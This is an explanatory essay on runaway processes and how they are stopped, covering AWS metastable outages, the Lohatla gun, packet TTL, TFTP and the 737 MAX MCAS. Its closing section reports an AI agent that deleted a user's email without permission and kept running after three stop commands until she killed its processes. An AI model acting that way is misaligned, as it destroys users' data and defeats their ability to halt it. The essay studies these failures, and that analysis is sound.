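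Removing the cause of a failure may not stop the process it started. Restoring the address record did not clear DWFM's queue, which was now keeping itself full. The engineers had to notice, diagnose and correct a second failure, and what they had learned about DNS helped little. Knight's engineers also had trouble acting on a cause, because their attempt to undo the latest change made the trading worse. Brooker (2021), commenting on the work of Bronson and colleagues, treats the sustaining loop as the root cause of a metastable failure. That view is more useful during an outage, because someone has to break the loop.

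Repairing the record before 2:25 could have prevented the second failure. Leases expired slowly, so if engineers had made the repair within a few minutes, far fewer servers would have needed new leases at the same time, and DWFM might well have handled the load. Once the second failure had begun, repairing the record could not end it.

Only part of the eleven hours after the repair was a self-sustaining overload. The clear case is DWFM's collapse, which lasted at most three hours. After 5:28 a.m. another system, Network Manager, had a large backlog of network settings to send out, and new instances often started without a working connection. The backlog shrank as Network Manager worked through it with engineers' help. In the last few hours, some customers' requests failed because of the throttles, which engineers began to relax at 11:23 a.m.

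### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The delayed network settings also set off a loop in the Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads traffic across many machines. It removes any machine that fails to respond to a health check. That morning it put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines could fail the check. The load balancer removed them, then returned them to service when the next check succeeded.

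This switching back and forth added work for the health-check system and slowed it down. The late checks triggered an automatic failover, a safeguard that takes a whole group of machines in one location out of use. This left some applications with too few machines for their traffic.

Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. The failover was built to remove machines that had failed, and it had no limit on how much capacity it could remove when the health checks were wrong.

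An automatic repair also caused trouble in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service. When login credentials expired on some groups of machines, Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines. It could not start new ones while EC2 was impaired, so it left the groups partly modified and unusable. At 6:45 a.m. engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing. They restored the last groups at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the address repair.

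### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for metastable failures, in which a temporary trigger is followed by an effect that keeps the system degraded. According to their slides, they searched more than 600 reports. They describe 22 failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter, where several of the researchers had inside access. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

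Repeated requests sustained the failure in more than half of the cases. In other cases, queues grew under load, or handling errors took more work than normal operation. Engineers' errors, including faulty updates and hidden bugs, made up about 45 percent of the triggers, and about 35 percent of the incidents involved a burst of load. Almost half of the incidents had more than one trigger.

The listed outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most often between 4 and 10 hours. In over 55 percent of them, engineers shed load by throttling or dropping requests, and other engineers restarted machines or added capacity. Automation reportedly contributed to only one recovery, from a failure of Microsoft's DNS service in April 2021 that lasted little more than an hour. People seem to have ended nearly all the rest, although many of the reports are too brief to confirm this.

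These numbers do not show how often metastable failures happen, because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages. A system that recovered by itself in two minutes would not appear. Huang and colleagues also relied on judgment, and they mark several cases as only plausible. The AWS figure is the most informative because it is a share of a meaningful total. Metastable failures made up about a quarter of the worst outages at a company with a great deal of experience in preventing them. The study is from 2022, so it does not include the October 2025 outage.

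Brooker thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. If he is right, these problems are probably not unique to cloud computing.

### When an overload ends unaided

Researchers, several of whom work at AWS, have recently worked out mathematically whether a simple system that gets stuck will recover if left alone.

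Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Senders that get no answer within five seconds repeat the request, up to five times. The load rose to 15 a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server was still overloaded at the end of the simulation, 30 minutes later. When the queue could hold only 35, the server recovered.

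Engineers make queues long to avoid losing requests in a burst of traffic, but here the longer queue keeps the server overloaded because requests wait in it too long. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer comes long after the sender has stopped waiting. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. The server rejects requests that arrive when the shorter queue is full, but those that get in are answered in time and cause no repeats.

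Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, modelled a busier server, which receives 9.5 requests a second and can handle 10. If senders never repeat a request, there is no metastable state. A queue of 100 shrinks by an average of half a request a second and clears in a little over three minutes. If senders repeat requests after nine seconds, the queue tends to shrink only while fewer than about 65 requests are waiting. Above that, repeats tend to keep it full. A simulated server was still stuck ten minutes after a 200-second burst.

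This happened only at loads between about 9 and 10.5 new requests a second. Below that range the server recovered, and above it the server was overloaded even without a burst. A metastable system can therefore work well for months at its usual load, which makes it hard to recognise in advance.

Alvaro and colleagues also proved that in their model a full queue will eventually drain with probability 1, so Stein's law holds here too. Requests arrive at random, and sooner or later a quiet spell is long enough for the server to catch up. But for one model of two linked servers, based on a real service, the time scale for settling into normal behaviour was 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. No operator would wait that long, so the guarantee is no use in practice.

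The proof depends on senders giving up after a fixed number of attempts. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated senders that never give up and a queue with no maximum length. The server could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. It recovered from a small surge, but after a large one the backlog grew without limit. Capping the number of attempts can therefore end an overload that would otherwise continue forever, but the system can still stay overloaded long after the surge has passed.

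Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to components that each return to a stable state when left alone, but disturb one another as they do so. For example, when a sender repeats a request to get an answer, the repeated request delays the answers to other senders. They treat overload as only one symptom of the problem. They also describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, which resembles the load balancer's switching in October 2025.

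### Automatic limits on load

Engineers have several automatic ways to keep repeated requests from overwhelming a server. The simplest is backoff, in which a sender waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that backoff eliminated the failure in their simulation, where senders without it repeated their requests every four steps forever.

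Backoff helps less when each sender repeats a request only once. In the 300-request example, delaying the repeats by a minute gives the server a minute to recover before they arrive. But if it is still overloaded by then, it again receives 560 requests every second, 280 new and 280 delayed.

A cap on retries reduces the total load, but it has to apply to all traffic together, because a cap on each request still allows the load to double, or worse. If a request passes through three programs in a chain and each tries three times, the last server in the chain can receive it 27 times. The table shows different limits applied to the same server, which can handle 300 requests a second, assuming that every request it accepts is late and that senders do not repeat refused requests.

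| Limit | Load per second | After the trigger is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One repeat for each of 280 requests | 560 | Overload persists |
| Repeats capped at 10 percent of new requests | 308 | Overload persists |
| Repeats capped at 5 percent of new requests | 294 | Queue shrinks by 6 a second |
| Half of new requests refused, one repeat for each of the rest | 280 | Queue shrinks by 20 a second |

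The second and third rows differ only slightly, and an engineer who chose a 10 percent cap when the server was receiving 250 requests a second would have been right at the time. A cap that works today may fail after a few months of traffic growth.

Load shedding, in the last row, works even when the repeats are out of control, but it turns away people whose requests the server could normally have handled. How much to shed depends on the system. Alvaro and colleagues found that a 16 percent cut in new requests, from 9.5 to 8 a second, was enough for a quick recovery in their model. A full queue took about ten seconds to clear, barely longer than the senders waited for an answer, so a small reduction probably let many answers arrive in time.

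In software, a circuit breaker stops all calls to a service when too many of them fail, say more than 10 percent. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* points out two drawbacks. The breaker gives the system two very different ways of behaving, which makes testing harder, and it can delay recovery by cutting off traffic that the service could still have handled.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that shedding load treats the symptom, and that a server should instead process original requests before retries. In the retry storm they simulated, this can prevent the failure without the delays of backoff. The server must be able to tell retries from original requests, however, and the method would not obviously have helped DWFM, where nearly every server was waiting for its lease and none had priority over the others.

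In May 2025, five months before the outage, Isaacs and colleagues wrote that load shedding and similar mechanisms prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in public clouds. The remaining failures are mostly ones that the limits do not fit. They also explained that testing finds few of these in advance because an engineer would have to try too many combinations of load, queue length and waiting time on a real system, where each test can take hours.

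After the outage, Amazon turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to throttle work in EC2's data propagation systems according to queue length. Like the pause in E-mini trading, a limit based on queue length can act whatever caused the backlog. Amazon is also adding tests of DWFM's recovery process. The tests will catch this fault only if they include a very large number of servers that all need a lease at once, because DWFM would have caught up at a smaller scale.

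## Processes that end by exhaustion, from gun magazines to network packets

The overload at AWS could last for hours because DWFM kept adding work to its own queue. A process that uses up a fixed stock has to stop when the stock runs out, whether or not anyone notices the failure, as a gun does when its magazine is empty. The well-known accident at Lohatla, South Africa, in October 2007 is probably not an example, although the anti-aircraft gun involved is said to have fired out of control until its magazines were empty.

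### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, soldiers at an army training centre were firing a row of eight Oerlikon 35 mm guns when the rightmost gun swung left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. But three days later the defence minister told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and that each magazine could hold 137 rounds (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*).

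Other reports give different figures for the burst. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) covers the same speech but gives the time as one-eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds, eight shots would take just under one second, and an eighth of a second would allow only one shot.

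A full magazine of 137 rounds would have lasted about 15 seconds, so unless the crew had loaded far fewer, the burst ended well before the ammunition ran out. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combines the two stories into a burst of one-eighth of a second that ended when the gun "ran out of ammo". That is plausible only if the gun was almost empty when it started firing.

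None of these accounts establishes what ended the burst. The crew had just resumed firing after technicians repaired a stoppage, so a gunner may have been holding the trigger when the gun swung, and then let go. In that case it was not a runaway gun in the usual sense, because the soldiers meant it to fire, though not in that direction. Alternatively, the gun may have jammed again. A burst of a second or two left almost no time for anyone else to intervene.

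### The dispute over the cause

The software theory came largely from Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company. He told ITWeb he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the mid-1990s and that the manufacturer had reportedly warned against fully automatic control of this model. He suspected faults in both the software and the safeguards. Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's thought a simple mechanical failure was more likely, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

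In January 2008 the army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the board found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigation also ruled out software, according to Engelbrecht.

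The mechanical explanation also fits what Lekota told parliament. The guns were set to manual, so the crew aimed each one and then clamped its barrel in place. Computerised safety boundaries applied only in electric mode. But the public knows the board's findings mainly through the minister. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* records an opposition politician's later demand for the full report, which the government had not released.

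After the findings, Young argued that the gun had apparently lacked end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. He said they would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic power. They would have automatically kept the gun from pointing the wrong way, whether the fault was in a pin or a program. The opposition politician made a similar point about fixed safety pins that limit the firing area.

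### Breaking the belt

An ordinary runaway machine gun is a clearer case of exhaustion. Releasing the trigger is the gun's stopping rule, and it should make a part called the sear catch the moving bolt. If the sear is too worn to hold the bolt, the gun keeps firing after the soldier lets go.

A runaway machine gun will stop when its ammunition runs out, but soldiers learn not to wait. The instructions in the US Army's maintenance manual for the M249 machine gun, *TM 9-1005-201-23&P*, are to break the ammunition belt while keeping the weapon pointed in a safe direction. At around 800 rounds a minute, a 200-round belt lasts 15 seconds. Breaking it after three seconds leaves 160 rounds unfired, and keeping the gun pointed in a safe direction makes the first 40 much less dangerous.

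Breaking the belt stops the gun even if the soldier doesn't know what is wrong with it. Disconnecting the order router at Knight would also have worked without knowing the fault, but nobody there had instructions to do it.

*Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a 2021 opinion piece in Common Dreams, explains that Scharre uses the runaway gun as a metaphor for autonomous weapons. The gun keeps firing because nothing in it detects the error, but a soldier can still stop it by breaking the ammunition belt. The article argues that autonomous weapons by definition have no such safeguard. That is true of a weapon nobody can reach after launch, though its ammunition supply still limits it.

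### A limit that may be too high

If a process can use at most N units of some stock, and each unit can do harm of at most h, then the total harm H satisfies

H ≤ N × h

This inequality does not include the time to intervention, so the limit holds even if nobody is watching. The limit is only as accurate as the figure for h, which depends on where the harm falls. The same shell could pass harmlessly over a firing range or kill several people in a line of guns.

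At Lohatla, a burst of at most about 20 shells killed or injured 24 people. The seven other guns had crews of four, or 28 people in all. If the casualties came mainly from these crews, the burst hit most of them while the gun may still have had over 100 rounds left. The size of the magazine made little difference because nearly all the harm was done long before the ammunition could run out.

A smaller stock of ammunition might have helped but would have interfered with the exercise. Two days earlier, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each gun. At ten rounds per load, crews would have had to load each gun 50 to 80 times to fire that many, and ten shells fired along the line could still have killed people. End-stops would have prevented such a burst without limiting how much the crews could fire at their targets.

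### Packets with a counter

Data crosses the internet in packets, which machines called routers pass towards their destination. Designers gave each packet a limited number of passes between routers. If router A's directions send a packet to router B, and B's send it back to A, the packet is caught in a loop. This can happen briefly when a link fails and the routers have not all updated their directions.

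RFC 791 (1981), the specification of the Internet Protocol, puts a counter called "time to live" in every packet. The sender chooses a starting value of up to 255, the largest number that fits in the counter's eight bits. Each router subtracts at least one, and must discard the packet when the value reaches zero. The designers originally meant the counter to measure seconds, but routers usually need far less than a second to handle a packet, so it came to count the routers a packet passes through.

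The counter works even if nobody detects the loop and the routers' directions are wrong, because a router can subtract one without knowing the route. If one router in the loop fails to subtract, the others still do, so the counter takes longer to reach zero but still gets there.

However, the limit applies to each packet, not to the loop. Suppose each packet has 54 steps left on its counter when it enters a loop between two routers. If 1,000 new packets arrive every second, the routers together have to handle about 54,000 packet steps a second. The loop can overload the link for as long as new packets arrive, much as repeated requests can overload a server even though each sender gives up after a second attempt. Once the routers have correct directions again, the old packets soon disappear.

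### Ethernet loops and the Boston hospital

Ethernet, the usual technology for networks inside a building, sends messages called frames, which have no such counter. When a switch, the device that passes frames between machines, receives a frame meant for everyone on the network, it sends copies through all its other ports. If three switches form a ring, copies travel around it in both directions, and each switch delivers them again to its attached machines on every pass. Additional links can make the copies multiply until they fill the network.

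A full network limits how fast copies can circulate but not how long. Switches drop frames that do not fit, and the remaining copies keep the links busy. The circulation stops only when somebody unplugs a link or a protective feature blocks one.

Networks usually guard against loops with the spanning tree protocol. Switches exchange short messages to work out which links would complete a loop, then block those links and keep them as spares. These messages cross the same network as all other traffic, so an overloaded switch may fail to deliver them. If that lasts about 20 seconds, another switch may treat the path as broken and open a spare link. That can complete a loop, which overloads the network further and delays more of the messages.

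A failure of this kind disrupted the network of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, beginning on the afternoon of 13 November 2002. A researcher's program was moving a large amount of data at the time. The program was probably only the trigger, although some accounts blame it. The hospital had extended its network over the years until some equipment was about ten switches from the centre. The default settings of spanning tree were designed for paths of about seven, so the protocol could no longer reliably keep the network free of loops.

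The trouble lasted about four days. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, so staff went back to paper for orders and test results while the hospital's engineers and a team from the network equipment maker Cisco worked on the repair. The engineers ended the failure by rebuilding the network, putting routers between parts that only switches had connected. Waiting for the traffic to run out would not have worked, because hospital machines would have kept sending more.

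Routers helped because they do not normally pass on frames meant for everyone, so a loop in one part of the building no longer flooded the rest. Engineers later developed another remedy, a protocol called TRILL, which wraps Ethernet frames in an extra header with a hop counter. It lets a large network of switches use several paths at once, but it requires equipment that can read the new header.

### A file sent twice

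The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), a simple way of copying files between computers, had a fault that caused a runaway process, which ended by exhaustion although nobody had planned it that way. The sender divides a file into numbered blocks, usually of 512 bytes, and sends the next block only after the receiver acknowledges the current one. If no acknowledgment arrives in time, the sender resends the current block.

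RFC 1123 (1989), a standard for computers on the internet, calls the fault the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome". A single delay is enough to start it:

1. The acknowledgment of block 5 is late, so the sender sends block 5 again.
2. The late acknowledgment arrives, and the sender moves on to block 6.
3. The receiver acknowledges the second copy of block 5 too.
4. The sender responds to this second acknowledgment by sending block 6 again.

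Now two copies of block 6 are in transit. The receiver acknowledges both, and each acknowledgment causes the sender to send block 7, so every later block also goes out twice. Each acknowledgment produces only one block, so the number of copies does not double at each step. But the extra traffic can cause more delays, which can add more copies.

The repetition ends after the last block of the file, when the sender has nothing left to send, though a lost packet can end it sooner. In a file of 1,000 blocks, one delay at block 5 causes about 995 unnecessary transmissions. The file still arrives intact if the transfer finishes, so the waste is usually tolerable for one small file on a quiet network, but on a busy network the transfer may fail.

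RFC 1123 required senders to stop resending the current block when they receive a duplicate acknowledgment. This prevents step 4, so the waste no longer continues until the end of the file. The sender can still recover from lost packets because it resends a block if no acknowledgment arrives in time.

### Choosing how much to allow

A finite stock is a good safeguard when legitimate work needs much less than a dangerous failure would use. Internet packets meet this condition because they usually need no more than a few dozen steps, while a loop without a limit could use millions. Designers can therefore choose a limit in between without knowing much about normal routes or loops. At Lohatla, an exercise needed hundreds of shells per gun but fewer than 20 were enough for a disaster, so no ammunition limit could have allowed the exercise and prevented the disaster.

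The limit also has to rise as legitimate needs grow. RFC 1122 advises setting a packet's counter to about twice the number of steps in the longest path across the internet, to leave room for growth. If the value is too low, packets to distant machines never arrive, even when the network is working. Setting it too high does less harm, since a packet in a loop only circulates a little longer.

Running out of stock can also interrupt legitimate work, and the consequences vary. The Internet Protocol does not guarantee delivery of every packet, so programs that need reliable delivery already have ways to resend lost data. An interruption is much more dangerous when a pump is supplying a patient with a vital drug. A small reservoir limits an overdose, but somebody must refill it on time every day, even when the pump works properly.

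Automatic refilling avoids that work but removes the limit on the total. For example, a cap on retries that rises with each new request limits how fast a server's load can grow, but not how many retries the server eventually receives. If a person has to approve each refill, as with some step and spending limits for AI agents, the total stays limited unless the person approves by habit. Larger refills interrupt that person less often but let the process do more harm between approvals.

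## The Boeing 737 MAX, where three crews met the same automatic trim

The flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX had a limit on how far it could push the nose down, but the limit reset automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners until they crashed, killing 346 people. The day before the first crash, another crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely because the captain cut power to the motor that the software was using.

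The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, describes its original design. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also turn the stabilizer, using electric switches on the control wheel. This adjustment, called trimming, lets the aircraft hold its path without constant pressure on the control column.

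MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and one sensor reported too steep an angle. It then turned the stabilizer nose-down for at most nine or ten seconds, and turned it back once the reported angle fell below the threshold. This stopping rule depended on the sensor being right. On all three flights the left sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 on the Ethiopian Airlines one, so the reported angle stayed above the threshold.

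The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with their trim switches. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again five seconds later with its full allowance restored.

### A limit on each step

MCAS's first activation on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, according to flight data in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, and 4 is neutral. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 units a second.

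Suppose the stabilizer starts at s₀, every activation takes 2.5 units, and the pilots trim back u units after each one. At the end of the nth activation it stands at

s₀ − 2.5n + u(n − 1)

This formula sets no limit on n. The table starts from 5 units and assumes that the pilots' switches move the stabilizer about 0.2 units a second, roughly the rate the Ethiopian data suggest.

| Pilots trim back after each activation | Net loss per round | When the stabilizer is fully nose-down |
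| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No second round | Never (it stays at 2.5 units) |
| 1 unit | 1.5 units | Third activation, after about 45 seconds |
| 2 units | 0.5 units | Sixth activation, after about 2 minutes |
| 2.5 units | None | Never, if the pilots keep it up |

A small nose-up correction with the trim switches can be worse than none, because it undoes little of the automatic nose-down trim and allows the system to apply the full amount again. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation, but would have had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up.

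### Two Lion Air crews

On 28 October 2018, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the Lion Air aircraft's nose lifted for takeoff and ran for the whole flight. His airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and they trimmed it back up several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

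The captain then used the two cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor from both the automatic system and the pilots' own trim switches. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight.

Turning the power back on was risky, but it showed that the switches controlled the problem. The captain only had to recognise that the stabilizer was moving when it shouldn't, a failure for which pilots already had a checklist. He didn't need to know about MCAS, and he had probably never heard of it. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that the next day's crew didn't know it existed.

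After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the written defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. The captain had stopped the automatic trim on his flight, but the next crew took over the same aircraft with the same bad sensor.

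That crew also trimmed back the first two activations. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which was a second way to stop MCAS because it could not act while the flaps were out. They apparently did not realise this, because they then retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times.

If each of these activations had run its full length, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer more than 50 units in total, about three times its entire range. The crew must have cut many of them short, since a full activation, a full correction and the five-second wait take about 26 seconds, and only about 14 such rounds fit into six minutes. They responded quickly and mostly successfully, but each response gained them only five seconds before the next activation. They did not fully counter the last few, and the process ended only when the aircraft hit the sea, killing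 all 189 people aboard.

It is unclear why the crew never used the cut-out switches. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which suggests they were at least partly occupied with their instruments. According to Euronews (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

### The Ethiopian crew

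Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. It told them to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines added the warning to its flight manual, and Aviation Week concluded that the crew of Flight 302 apparently knew about MCAS when they left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

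| Time since first activation | Event | Stabilizer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS activates | 2.1 units |
| 14 seconds | Captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 seconds | MCAS activates again for about 7 seconds | about 0.4 (calculated) |
| 28 to 37 seconds | Captain trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | Crew cut power to the motor | 2.3 |
| 43 seconds | MCAS commands a third movement | 2.3 |
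| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Power is back on | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | Recording ends | |

The captain's first correction recovered 0.2 units of trim, and five seconds after it ended, MCAS began a second command that removed almost two units. But the crew then used the right cutout switches within 38 seconds of the first activation, far sooner than anyone stopped Knight's order router, and the third MCAS command did not move the stabilizer.

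The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer at 2.3 units instead of the 5.6 set for takeoff. They also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand wheel. The first officer tried the wheel more than a minute later and reported that it was "not working."

The aircraft had also gained speed because the engines stayed close to takeoff thrust. It was flying at 332 knots when the crew cut power to the electric trim, and at 367 knots two and a half minutes later. Air pressure grows with the square of speed, so the pressure on the tail had risen by about 22 percent. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* describes simulator runs suggesting that the aircraft was too fast and too far out of trim for anyone to correct it with the wheel alone.

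During those two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The aircraft climbed unevenly from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield, nearly to the altitude they had requested. The captain then said that they couldn't raise the nose enough, and added, "Put them up." The cockpit recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian investigators thought the pilots were probably "trying to find other means to relieve the force", according to FlightGlobal.

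With power restored, the crew made two brief trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft went into its final dive. All 157 people aboard died.

Knight's leftover positions also outlasted the halt, but Knight had a day to sell them, while the Ethiopian pilots had to physically hold the controls against a mistrimmed stabilizer. The order of their steps mattered a great deal. If they had held the trim switch for 11 more seconds before cutting the power, the stabilizer, moving at about 0.2 units a second, would have returned to 4.6 units, where it stood before MCAS first acted. MCAS could not have interfered, because the pilots' switches overrode it while they were in use. This is easy to calculate afterwards, but a pilot who believes he has seconds to stop a runaway has an obvious reason to cut the power first.

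### "Immediate action"

The software did not limit the total trim movement, so Boeing's safety case depended on the pilots to do so. It assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement, override it with the normal controls and take "immediate action" to relieve the control force by trimming or by changing the flight conditions. It also assumed that they would follow the runaway stabilizer checklist if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions and treated the forces after such a failure as too brief to matter.

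On this basis Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of hazard. The grade determines how strict the safety requirements are, so optimism about how pilots would respond could lead to a weaker design.

The NTSB mainly objected to how Boeing had tested the assumption. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger it, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. On the Ethiopian flight, the stick shaker had been running for 76 seconds when MCAS first acted. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, said that the pilots in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

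All three crews did respond in one way that Boeing had assumed they would. They trimmed against the force, but this reset MCAS and allowed it to move the trim again. MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed, or by itself after nine or ten seconds, so it looked less like the continuous movement that Boeing expected pilots to recognise as a runaway. Pilots could have reacted instantly and correctly to each activation and still missed the pattern.

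The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can set off when they predict how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop methods for checking such predictions. In May 2023 a working group that the General Aviation Manufacturers Association had convened still listed pilot response time among twelve topics for recommendations on cockpit design and certification (GAMA, 2023).

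### How far the three flights can be compared

The Ethiopian bureau named the MCAS activations as the probable cause of the Ethiopian crash, while American and French investigators wanted more attention to what the pilots did, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself after the bureau left them out of the final report.

The French bureau, the BEA, agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash. But it argued that the crew had trimmed too little with the electric switches and had not reduced thrust when the speed became excessive, which together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable (quoted in AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report*, 2023). The flight data are consistent with this argument, but the crew's actions don't excuse the design. A crew facing a false stall warning has a reason to keep its speed up.

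The three flights differed in ways that may have affected their outcomes. The crew that landed had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was travelling to another assignment. The Ethiopian crew had a sensor error almost three times as large as the Lion Air one, as well as a caution light for the sensor's heating. They had taken off from an airfield at 7,656 feet and were flying very fast. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash alone.

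Three cases are too few to show how often a typical crew would have succeeded. But the Ethiopian flight shows that a crew could know about MCAS, use the right switches and still crash, and the first Lion Air flight shows that a crew could survive without knowing what had moved the stabilizer.

### A limit on the sum

In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. The system now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and can never move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Dan Elwell, the FAA's deputy administrator, told Congress that a difference of 5.5 degrees or more between the sensors would disable MCAS, and that it could not operate a second time until the problem was "completely resolved" (Shepardson, 2019).

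On each of the three flights, the two sensors differed by about 20 degrees or more, so the revised MCAS would not have activated. If both sensors were wrong by a similar amount, the comparison would not detect the error, but the second change would still limit the total trim. In the formula above, n stays at 1 however often the pilots trim, so the sum cannot exceed the limit on a single step.

The third change lets a crew keep control without diagnosing the fault or finding a switch. The stabilizer may still be out of position afterwards, but the pilots still have electric trim and can use it without triggering another activation.

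## Language-model agents that kept going until someone stopped them

MCAS stopped when a sensor reading fell below a fixed threshold. An agent built on a language model usually stops instead when the model produces a message that the job is done. If that message never comes, a limit or a person has to end the run.

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program around the model, which works roughly like this:

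1. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line.
2. The model replies with text that names a tool and the details of how to use it.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the history of the task.
4. The program sends the history back to the model, which names the next action.

The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. Stopping therefore depends partly on the model's judgement. An engineer could test whether Power Peg's old rule compared two counts of shares correctly, but it is much harder to test whether a model will correctly judge when a report is thorough enough or an inbox tidy enough.

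Agents can misjudge when to stop even on easy tasks. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent asked to calculate an average profit from a file. It had the right figure within a few turns, but the stopping rule never took effect, and the agent kept rereading the file and recalculating the same figure until an automatic turn limit ended the run.

Long runs get expensive because the model has to reread the history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model reads about 325,000 tokens over 25 steps and about 3.2 million over 80. To save money and stay within the model's input limit, many agents replace older history with a summary. This is called compaction, and the summary can leave out something important.

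### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost much of her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and files. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), Yue explained that her real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction.

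A screenshot Yue published shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals. The agent kept running commands to delete mail, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. The agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", she wrote in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

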